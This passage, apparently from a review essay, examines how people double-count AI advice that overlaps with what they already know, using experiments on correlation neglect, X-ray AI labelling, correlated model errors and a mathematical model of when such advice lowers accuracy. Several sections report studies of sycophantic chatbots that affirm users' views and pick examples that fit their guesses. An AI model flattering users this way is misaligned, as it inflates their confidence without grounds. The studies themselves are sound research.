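The Math treatment fits less well because, although its median χ was 0.00, individual participants varied widely. The standard deviation was 0.54, about the same as in the original overlapping task (0.51) and more than twice that in Alternating (0.23). Advice on the method corrected the typical answer but didn't make people consistent. Some may have made arithmetic mistakes, and others may have followed the advice without understanding it. Seeing the two set-ups side by side seems to have helped people understand the problem better.

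The participants were also mostly university students, who can usually double one number and subtract another. Arithmetic could be a larger obstacle for other people, or for overlap that is harder to correct for. Enke and Zimmermann warn that their findings on the cause apply to one fairly simple kind of correlation. Participants got no feedback in the main tasks, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the overlap after seeing their mistakes. Traders in the asset market did get feedback, but they hardly improved.

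Enke and Zimmermann also chose not to separate noticing the overlap from working out how to remove it. They argue that the distinction matters little in practice, because a reminder that many newspapers use the same press agency would probably help with both. Their argument is reasonable when the original estimates can be recovered, as they could in every version of this experiment.

### Later work on the cause

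Research on related errors mostly supports the idea that people have an incomplete understanding of where their information comes from. In *Inattentive Inference*, Graeber (2023) studied how people draw conclusions from information with more than one cause. A customer's review, for example, depends on both the product's quality and the customer's taste. Participants attributed too much to the cause that mattered to them. The number of these errors changed with where the experiment directed their attention, but not with how much they stood to lose by being inattentive. Graeber concludes that participants erred because they failed to notice the other cause, not because they lacked ability or wanted to avoid effort.

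People also divide into those who see the problem and those who miss it when a source shows them only selected evidence. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected completely for the missing evidence, while many answered exactly as if it did not exist.

People who fail to notice a problem are unlikely to doubt their answers. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested a related idea in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (2023). They gave 1,381 people online 15 reasoning tasks, including an adapted version of the container task. After each task, some participants could bet on their own answer, bid in an auction for a bonus that depended on it, or vote for it in a committee. For some kinds of error, people who were wrong backed their answers less strongly, so the group's result was better than its average member's answer. But people who ignored the overlap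 backed their answers about as strongly as people who allowed for it, so the group's result was hardly better for correlation neglect. Doubling the stakes did not significantly change how often people answered the 15 tasks correctly.

The same researchers tentatively class correlation neglect as an error that comes from a strong but misleading intuition rather than from complexity. This can be reconciled with Enke and Zimmermann's emphasis on complexity. Extra messages make the overlap harder to see, and people who don't see it have no reason to find the container task difficult, because averaging four numbers is an easy and natural response.

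A more general theory of complexity fits less well. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) found that people's decisions usually respond too little to the facts that should determine them, especially when people feel unsure, and that complexity is part of the reason. Naive participants in the container task did respond too little to computers B, C and D, but they responded far too much to A, which a general tendency to underreact cannot explain.

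Effort may matter more when people have to revise a view they already hold. In *Sticky Models* (Grass, Schirmer and Siemers, 2025), people formed a view of how to predict an outcome and then saw data on new variables. Their final views stayed close to their earlier ones, partly because they put little effort into revising them. A doctor who forms an opinion before she sees the AI's output is also revising a view, so the finding that money does not help may not fully apply to her.

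A rival explanation is that repeating a fact gives it more influence by drawing attention to it, even when people know it isn't new. In an experiment by Conlon (2025), participants chose between options with several attributes. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute made them pay more attention to it and less to the others, even when they already knew the value and could see that the message was redundant. Similarly, if an AI flags an opacity, the doctor may know she has already seen it and still give less thought to the patient's history. Explaining the overlap to her would correct double counting but might not redirect her attention.

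### When nobody says what the AI used

Enke and Zimmermann gave their participants every chance to notice the overlap, but people who use AI advice often have to discover it for themselves. Theorists usually assume that they won't notice it. According to *Correlation Concern* (2021), models of correlation neglect commonly assume that people treat signals as independent whenever they don't know how the signals are related. Amin and colleagues likewise assume that a person working with an AI takes its agreement with her as independent confirmation.

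The three-step account gives this assumption some support. If people overlook an overlap that a diagram has shown them, they are unlikely to look for one that nobody has mentioned. In Enke and Zimmermann's newspaper experiment, readers had to find the overlap themselves. The same effect appeared among the 74 participants who regularly read newspapers and were interested in economics, so familiarity with the material did not prevent it.

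Correlation neglect disappeared when participants had only two messages, but this result applies only in a special case to a doctor combining her own opinion with one AI's. In the two-message task, the average already contained everything the participant knew, so copying it was correct. Copying an AI's answer is correct only if the AI has used all of the doctor's evidence and weighed it properly. Her opinion may also rest on many separate observations, any of which the AI may have used, so her problem is more complex than combining two messages.

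Even a doctor who suspects an overlap may be unable to remove it. Participants in the container task could recover the original estimates exactly, but a doctor who sees only a flag or a probability from an AI does not know what to subtract. A hint to think about where the advice came from might make her suspicious, but she still would not know how much to discount the advice.

The best she can do is allow for both possibilities. In the earlier example of 150 patients with an opacity, suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the AI merely repeats the opacity and that it has independent evidence. An AI that repeats the opacity flags 60 ill and 90 healthy patients, while an independent one flags 36 ill and 9 healthy. On average she should expect flags for 48 ill and 49.5 healthy patients, so the probability of illness after a flag is 49%. This is much closer to the correct figure for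 pure repetition (40%) than to the one for independent evidence (80%), because an AI that repeats the opacity flags every one of these patients, so a flag makes repetition more likely.

To reach 49%, the doctor has to think of the possibility of overlap. There is some evidence that people reason well about such possibilities when someone sets them out. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, showed participants conflicting accounts of how several variables were related. Many participants worked out which correlations each account implied and rejected the accounts that contradicted the data. However, the experimenters had supplied the alternatives, as in the Alternating treatment.

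Without such a prompt, the error may persist. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, develop a theory in which people ignore information that seems irrelevant given what they already believe, and so may never discover that they are wrong. A doctor who assumes the AI's opinion is independent of her own has no reason to track whether she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, although such a record could reveal the overlap. Some doctors might still notice the pattern from experience. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, found that people are good on average at spotting statistical patterns in small data sets. But participants who saw identical data disagreed about which variables mattered, and some consistently ignored relevant ones.

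## How AI advice comes to repeat what a person already knows

Enke and Zimmermann deliberately built overlap into the container task, but with AI advice it arises unintentionally. The AI may work from the same X-ray as the doctor, or it may have learned from other doctors' opinions. A chatbot may repeat what its user has just typed. Several AI systems may make the same mistakes, so consulting a second or third adds little. Most research on these overlaps shows that they exist, but not whether people allow for them.

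### The same X-ray

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI based its predictions on the chest X-ray alone. The radiologists always had the same X-ray, so the AI had no information about the patient that they lacked. In half of the conditions, the radiologists also had the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues name the shared X-ray as a possible source of dependence between the AI's and the radiologists' opinions, and they measured that dependence.

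Two readers of the same image may still draw different information from it. The experiment used the AI that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) developed at Stanford and described in *CheXpert*. It shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and gives a probability for each of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart. A radiologist may see fine detail that disappears at that size, and the AI may respond to patterns that she overlooks. *CheXpert* compared the AI with three radiologists on 500 cases and five conditions. For three of the conditions (an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them), the AI caught more cases than each radiologist did at the same rate of false alarms. It must have picked up something they missed or made better use of what they saw.

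The overlap in this case is probably large but not complete, and nobody can work out its size from a list of what the person and the AI each received. Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the share of the AI's information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources.

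### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

To train an AI to read X-rays, researchers need images with answers attached. Irvin and colleagues collected 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. They had the radiologists' reports but not a confirmed diagnosis for each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues point out that no definitive test exists for most chest conditions.

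They built a program to turn these reports into labels. It searched each report's "Impression" section, where the radiologist summarises the key findings, for phrases from a list compiled by radiologists. It then used grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For instance, "No pleural effusion" gives a negative label for fluid around the lungs. The AI learned to predict these labels from the images.

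So the AI learned what a Stanford radiologist would probably have written about an image. This can still be useful to a doctor, because one radiologist's slip has little effect among thousands of reports. But a mistake that many radiologists make will not average out. Suppose they often mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. They will report such images as positive, and the AI will learn to do the same. The AI will then agree with a doctor who has the same habit, even though it was not trained on any image she had read. Her signal and the AI's are not conditionally independent, because both are wrong about the same healthy patients.

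Testing the AI would not necessarily reveal such a mistake. For their final test, Irvin and colleagues asked five radiologists to read the 500 test images and used their consensus, rather than the written reports, as the correct answer. That removes the labelling program's errors, but an error common to the whole profession would still count as correct.

The labelling program can also create overlap between different AIs. According to *CheXbert* (2020), the same program labelled MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection of 377,110 chest X-rays. In a check against two radiologists, the program scored 0.97 out of 1 at finding mentions of a condition, but only 0.85 at recognising uncertain mentions. Two AIs that learned from different collections could therefore share its errors, and a doctor who consulted both might think she had two independent opinions.

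All of this evidence is about how the AI got its information. Irvin and colleagues did not study doctors using the AI, so their work cannot show that anyone mistakes its agreement for independent confirmation.

### A chatbot that returns the user's view

A chatbot's user creates much of the overlap between its advice and what she already knows. She describes the situation, chooses which facts to include and often reveals what she thinks. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

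An experiment about charity shows how much users can shape the advice they get. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversations with participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated its users' perspective.

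The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed the agreement, rating the chatbot's advice as closer to their initial opinion and more reassuring, but they also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. A person can notice that an adviser agrees with them without realising that it agrees because of what they told it. However, the advice had no detectable effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Because there is no correct amount to give, the experiment can show that the advice overlapped with participants' initial opinions, but not that anyone counted the overlap twice.

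Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a task with a correct answer. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. They typed their guess into a chat with GPT-5.1, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence. After three rounds they had seen two new sequences. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

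Suppose a participant thinks the narrow rule and the true rule are equally likely, and suppose one in ten random even sequences goes up by two. If the chatbot picks sequences at random from those that obey the rule, 8, 10, 12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one, a likelihood ratio of 10. Two such sequences raise her odds for the narrow rule to 100:1, a probability of 99%. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess, she will see sequences like these whichever rule is true, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that a person who updates correctly, but wrongly believes the examples are unbiased, becomes more and more certain of whatever guess she typed in.

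They assigned 557 people to different versions of the chatbot, four of which are shown here.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

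Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Very few participants found the rule, and participants became slightly more confident on average.

Random sequences often contradicted people's guesses and gave them good reason to lose confidence, while participants who saw only fitting examples missed that evidence. This explains most of the large gap between the first row and the last, so the gap is mostly not a measure of double counting. The small rise of 5.4 points is the part that resembles correlation neglect. Such a rise would be expected if participants treated the chatbot's examples as independent evidence, but Batista and Griffiths assume this in their model and did not measure it. Participants also had little way of knowing how the chatbot chose its examples.

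A broader experiment found that chatbots can favour users' views and still improve their decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected this to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

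In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, talking to a chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it no longer brought people closer together, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chat.

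Their explanation is that the chatbot also supplied useful information that participants had not considered. On this account, the advice only partly overlapped with what participants already knew, and the new information helped more than the repetition hurt. Participants' confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer. The rise may have been justified, since their answers had improved, but standard deviations of confidence and of accuracy are not comparable, so we can't tell whether confidence rose more than it should have.

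### AI systems that make the same mistakes

A careful user might check one AI's answer by asking another. This helps less if the two tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

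The pattern can be stronger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who followed the majority would often have missed it.

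Shared training data could explain why models give the same wrong answers, but these comparisons do not show that it does. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and models with quite different training could give the same one. Whatever the cause, a second model that repeats the first one's answer gives the user less confirmation than it seems to.

### What a group of advisers is worth

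A simple formula shows how much less. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity and are right on average. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one adviser's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, they always make the same error.

To find the variance of the average estimate, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *n*²:

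variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent advisers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Someone who treated them as independent would estimate her margin of error at 54% of its true size. The formula also applies to a doctor and a single AI. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, together they are worth 1.25 independent opinions.

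Adding more advisers soon helps very little. With ρ at 0.6, ten advisers are worth 1.56 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.66. As *n* grows, the value approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which here is 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on how precise they can be. The same reasoning applies to advisers who give yes-or-no answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the matching variance for the share of correct votes, which also levels off as voters are added.

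Two studies have measured ρ for language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better.

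| Group of judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges they are worth | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges made from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, an accuracy of 90.9%. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been 99.99% accurate.

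The three leading models in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, so a user would usually be right to believe any of them. But the correlation between their errors reduces how much a second model adds. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a mistake falls from 8% to under 1% when they agree. With a correlation of 0.56, it falls only to about 5%.

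Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Among the leading models, the average correlation in errors was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within the same company. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five of the small models raised this to 3.8. But the small models also made more errors, and the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula describes how variable an average is and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

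In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 348 people respond when several AIs agree. In one task, participants read a short profile, guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple decision trees, each 70% accurate, trained on the same 500 cases.

When a panel of three AIs contradicted their first answer, participants switched 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. Unanimity made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. Participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. Across all disagreements with the panel, participants' final answers were right 57% of the time when it was unanimous and 51% when it was split.

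People who ignored the overlap between the AIs would behave this way, but the experiment did not test whether participants took the overlap into account. Some may have switched for social reasons, since a few said they felt pressure to go along with the majority.

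## When overlapping advice lowers accuracy

Advice that repeats what a person already knows is less useful than new information, but it does not necessarily make her less accurate. Amin and colleagues published a mathematical model in February 2026 that shows when it does. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, receives an AI's estimate, and combines the two as if they were independent. The model gives her expected error for any strength of AI and any amount of overlap.

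### What the AI adds and how the person uses it

Amin and colleagues start from an equation that holds whatever mistake the person makes:

improvement from the AI = value of what the AI adds − penalty for how the person uses it

The value is how much the AI would improve the answers of a correct reasoner who started with the same information as the person. It cannot be negative, by the same reasoning as Good's theorem. The penalty measures how far the person's answers are from the correct reasoner's, which with squared errors is the average squared distance between them. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the AI.

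The value of an AI's advice depends on what the person already knows. Suppose an AI finds the right answer to a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer whenever a certain coin lands heads. Its advice is worthless to someone who can't see the coin, but anyone who sees it can work out the right answer every time. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between an AI's value to a particular person and its value on its own can be anything from zero upwards.

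To get predictions from the equation, Amin and colleagues have to describe where the information comes from and assume a specific mistake. They assume full correlation neglect.

### A common pool of sources

In the model, the person and the AI each draw small pieces of evidence from a common pool. Each piece is right on average, and the errors are independent of one another. The person and the AI each average the pieces they have. The overlap, written λ (lambda), is again the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has.

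A hypothetical doctor predicts how many weeks a patient will need to recover. Recovery times have a standard deviation of one week across patients. The doctor has 12 sources, such as blood tests and the patient's age, and each gives an estimate with a standard deviation of two weeks.

The model measures the quality of an estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of independent estimates add. An estimate based only on the average recovery time has a precision of 1, called the prior precision τ0. Each source has a precision of 1/4, so the doctor's 12 sources together have a precision τH of 3. An AI with four sources has a precision τA of 1. If the doctor already has three of those four, the overlap is 0.75.

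### Deriving the errors

Without the AI, the doctor combines the average recovery time with her own sources. Her total precision is τ0 + τH, so her expected squared error is 1/(τ0 + τH), or 0.25 in the example. The AI alone also uses the average recovery time, so its expected squared error is 1/(τ0 + τA).

A doctor who neglects the overlap thinks she has three independent pieces of information, with a total precision of *T* = τ0 + τH + τA. She weights each by its share of the total:

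estimate = (τ0 × average recovery time + τH × her own estimate + τA × the AI's estimate) / *T*

Each component contributes its variance times the square of its weight to the expected squared error. The doctor's own estimate contributes (τH/*T*)² × 1/τH = τH/*T*². The other two terms have the same form, so the three add up to (τ0 + τH + τA)/*T*² = 1/*T*. If the doctor were right about independence, this would be her whole expected squared error.

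The overlap adds another term, because her errors and the AI's tend to go in the same direction. The covariance between them is λ/τH. It enters the total twice, multiplied by both weights:

2 × (τH/*T*) × (τA/*T*) × (λ/τH) = 2λτA/*T*²

Her expected squared error is therefore

1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*²

The second term is zero if nothing overlaps, and correlation neglect then costs her nothing.

The correct reasoner's error depends on how much she knows about the overlap. If she can identify the shared sources, she removes them from the AI's average and adds only what is new. Her error is then 1/(τ0 + τH + (1 − λ)τA). Amin and colleagues assume that she knows the size of the overlap but has only the two overall estimates to work with. She can still subtract λ times her own estimate from the AI's and divide the result by 1 − λ, which leaves an estimate whose error is independent of hers. Its precision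 is

(1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

This is never more than (1 − λ)τA, and the two are equal when the AI has all of the doctor's sources.

### When the advice does harm

The advice makes the doctor worse when 1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*² is larger than 1/(τ0 + τH). Write *S* for τ0 + τH, so that *T* = *S* + τA, and multiply both sides by *ST*²:

*S*(*S* + τA) + 2λ*S*τA > (*S* + τA)²

Expanding both sides, cancelling what they have in common and dividing by τA leaves 2λ*S* > *S* + τA. The advice therefore does harm exactly when

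τA < (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)

Amin and colleagues derive the same threshold. If λ is one half or less, the right side is zero or negative, so no AI is weak enough to do harm. In the example, an overlap of 0.75 makes the threshold 0.5 × 4 = 2. The table shows expected squared errors for four AIs with this overlap.

| AI's sources (already the doctor's) | τA | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, neglecting overlap | Correct reasoner with two overall estimates | Correct reasoner who can identify the shared sources |
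|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.235 |
| 8 (6) | 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| 12 (9) | 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| 16 (12) | 4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor less accurate. A correct reasoner who saw the two overall estimates would gain 0.005 from the AI's information, but the doctor loses 0.015 by misusing it. With 12 sources, the gain is 0.024 and the loss is 0.009, so the doctor using the AI does better than either would alone. With 16 sources, the AI still helps the doctor, but the AI alone would do better than the doctor using it.

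A weak AI raises the doctor's error when more than half of its sources repeat hers, because a repeated source raises her error about as much as a new one lowers it. If the AI had only one source, her error would rise from 0.250 to 0.263 if she already had that source and fall to 0.235 if she didn't.

A stronger AI can help even if the doctor already knows just as large a share of its sources. When the AI repeats three of her 12 sources, those three count twice and the other nine count once, so her estimate gives the three too much weight. When it repeats all 12, each counts twice, and their weights relative to one another are correct again. Her estimate still gives too little weight to the four new sources and the average recovery time compared with those 12.

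The more expert a person is, the stronger an AI must be before it helps them. With the same overlap, an AI stops doing harm at a precision of 2 if the doctor's own precision is 3, but at a precision of 1 if the doctor's own precision is 1.

### A small loss of accuracy and a larger overconfidence

In this model, the harm to accuracy is never large. With an overlap of 0.75, the worst AI for the doctor has a precision of 0.8 and raises her expected squared error by about 4%. The largest increase for any overlap is 12.5%, which occurs when the AI adds nothing new and its precision is a third of τ0 + τH. In the example, the AI with four sources raises the doctor's typical error from 3.50 days to 3.57.

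Overlap has a much larger effect on her confidence. She believes her expected squared error is 1/*T*. With the weakest AI in the table, she therefore expects 0.20, but the true figure is 0.26, which is 30% higher. With the strongest, she expects 0.125, but the true figure is 0.219, which is 75% higher. Her estimates improve as the AI gets stronger, but her overconfidence grows.

The model scores only the estimate, so its 12.5% limit applies only to squared error and doesn't account for overconfidence. Overconfidence matters a great deal when the doctor has to decide whether to act, as when she counted the opacity twice and chose a dangerous treatment.

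### Low, middle and high overlap

Amin and colleagues use these formulas to describe what happens as an AI improves while the overlap stays the same. They call the result impairment when the doctor alone is the most accurate, complementarity when the doctor with the AI is, and automation when the AI alone is.

The AI alone becomes more accurate than the assisted doctor when

2λτA(τ0 + τA) > τH(τ0 + τH + τA)

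With the same doctor and three different overlaps, the pattern is as follows.

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best | Highest possible τA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (low) | Never | τA up to 5.49 | τA above 5.49 | 7.50 |
| 0.75 (middle) | τA below 2 | τA from 2 to 3.37 | τA above 3.37 | 4.00 |
| 0.90 (high) | τA below 3 | Never | τA above 3 | 3.33 |

The last column follows from the definition of overlap. An AI can't share more sources with the doctor than she has, so its precision can't exceed τH/λ.

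With low overlap, even a weak AI raises the doctor's accuracy, and the two together do best until the AI is much more accurate than she is. With moderate overlap, a weak AI lowers her accuracy, a better one raises it, and a still better one should work alone. With high overlap, the doctor and the AI together never beat the more accurate of the two working alone, so the best choice is whichever is more accurate.

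The line between low and middle overlap is always one half. The line between middle and high is

1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

which is 0.875 in the example. It depends on the prior. If the doctor had no useful prior knowledge, τ0 would be zero and the line would move to 1, so the high-overlap pattern would appear only when the AI's sources were all hers already. When most of her evidence counts twice, the average recovery time gets too little weight, and without a useful average to neglect, that part of the damage disappears.

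*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people improved more over working alone when the AI model had more information that they lacked. This is some evidence for the prediction that people gain more from an AI when it overlaps less with what they know. But people who weighed evidence correctly would also gain more from new information, so the finding does not show that anyone counted evidence twice.

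### Does overlap stay the same as AI improves?

The three patterns rely on the earlier assumption that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify it by supposing that the AI draws its sources at random from everything it could access. If that pool contains 16 sources, including all 12 of the doctor's, a random four will include three of hers on average, and a random eight will include six. The average overlap is 0.75 in both cases, and in a large pool the actual overlap will be close to the average.

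They expect this to hold across generations of language models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. But they note that the overlap can change if an AI gains access to a new kind of data, such as readings from a new sensor, or if people change what they pay attention to.

Developers choose training data deliberately, and there is some evidence that overlap differs between AIs. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap for people answering multiple-choice questions with one of two language models, and found 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b and 0.07 for the more capable GPT-4o. Both figures are far below one half, so on this theoretical model even full neglect would not have made these people less accurate than they were alone. The comparison covers only two language models, from different companies, so it can't establish a trend.

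Exam questions provide less direct evidence. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 language models' judgements of question difficulty with results from real test-takers. The correlation with actual difficulty rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.36 for GPT-5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but fell from 0.40 to 0.25 on SAT maths questions. The more capable models agreed with each other more than with the test-takers. The models' own wrong answers matched human difficulty even less closely than their judgements did.

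If difficulty is some indication of overlap, the overlap between people and AI may rise in one field and fall in another as models improve. But two students can find the same question hard for different reasons, so Li and colleagues did not measure overlap in the model's sense. It is safer to treat constant overlap as a simplifying assumption than as a prediction about the next AI system.

### Does the AI always win in the end?

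Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting the overlap. The example shows why. Once the AI has all 12 of the doctor's sources and four more, her own estimate adds no information. Copying the AI's estimate would give her an error of 0.200, the lowest she can achieve. But she gives her own estimate a weight of 3/8 because she thinks it contains independent evidence, so her error is 0.219.

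A person who reasons correctly never does worse than the AI alone, because she can always copy its answer if her own information adds nothing. So removing her from the decision can improve accuracy only if she reasons incorrectly, in this case by neglecting correlation. Amin and colleagues point out that if people neglected correlation less, AI would have to be more capable before automation became the better choice.

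Even if people never learn, the conclusion holds only when the AI can access enough of the evidence. The model allows for sources the AI cannot access, such as something a doctor notices when she examines a patient, and these limit how accurate the AI can become. Suppose the AI can access only 12 sources. The doctor has nine of these and three more from the examination, so the overlap is still 0.75. With all 12 sources, the AI has a precision of 3 and an error of 0.250 on its own, while the doctor with the AI has an error of 0.235. The AI would need 14 sources to overtake her, two more than it can access.

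In this model, automation is therefore inevitable only if the AI can draw on enough information, relative to what the person knows, to reach the threshold. It will always reach the threshold if it can eventually access everything she knows. In medicine, that access may depend less on the AI than on how much of an examination ends up in the patient's record.

### How much depends on the other assumptions

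The derivation of the doctor's error used only variances and a covariance, so it holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, as long as she weights the estimates by their precision. Normality matters for the claim that a weighted average is the best a correct reasoner can do. Kong and colleagues also built a version for yes-or-no decisions. If the person starts from even odds and gives the AI full weight, its thresholds match those of Amin and colleagues with τ0 set to zero.

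The assumption that evidence simply adds up is more restrictive. In the pool of sources, another source always means the same thing, whatever else the doctor knows. The meaning of real evidence often does depend on what else the doctor knows, as in the example of the AI with the coin. For instance, an AI's reading of an X-ray may be worth more to a doctor who knows the patient's history than to one who doesn't. The radiologist study's broader term, signal dependence neglect, covers such cases.

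The model also assumes that everyone neglects the overlap completely. Enke and Zimmermann found that some people removed most of it while others ignored it. Kong and colleagues could reject full neglect in their data but could not determine precisely how aware people were of the overlap. A mixed group can gain on average from an AI that harms some of its members. With the AI that has four sources, people who neglect the overlap have an error of 0.260, and people who allow for it have an error of 0.245. If fewer than about 32% of the group neglect it, the group's average error falls below 0.250.

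People in the model also never change how they use the AI. Amin and colleagues leave it to future research whether people would learn about the overlap from repeated use. The experience of the traders in Enke and Zimmermann's asset market gives some reason to doubt that they would. But a doctor could learn something simpler, such as to copy an AI that is usually more accurate than she is. Copying the strongest AI in the example would eliminate her loss even if she never understood its cause, but copying the weakest would double her error.

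### When the person chooses what to read

The doctor in the model also uses the same sources whether or not she has an AI. In practice, she may read less once she has its estimate, and the effect on her accuracy depends on which sources she drops. The AI with 12 sources shares nine of them with her. If she drops those nine and keeps the three that only she has, her error falls from 0.235 to 0.211 because she no longer counts anything twice. If she instead drops the three that only she has, her error rises to 0.275, which is worse than if she had kept all her sources and never seen the AI.

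A person may also stop looking for evidence too early, even if she reasons correctly about the evidence she has. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies someone who receives an AI's advice and then decides how much effort to spend gathering more evidence. She updates her beliefs correctly, so she does not show correlation neglect. The paper evaluates the expected quality of her final decision and does not count the effort she saves.

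If only two states are possible, such as having a disease or not, they prove that the AI's advice never makes the doctor's decisions worse on average, but it can when there are three or more. In one of their examples, a treatment helps severe cases a lot and mild cases a little, but harms a third kind of patient. Without the AI, the doctor would gather more information before deciding. The AI's advice can make her sure enough to stop looking, even though that information would have improved her decision more than the advice does. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns everything the doctor cares about, including her effort.

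In a problem with four possible states, Chen and colleagues find that advice can instead draw attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. They also prove that whenever some advice does harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. In the model of Amin and colleagues, decisions also get worse and then better as an AI with middle overlap improves. So if a hospital found that its doctors did worse with a weak AI and better with a stronger one, it could not tell from that pattern whether the doctors had counted evidence twice or stopped looking for it too soon.

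## What happened when radiologists were given AI predictions

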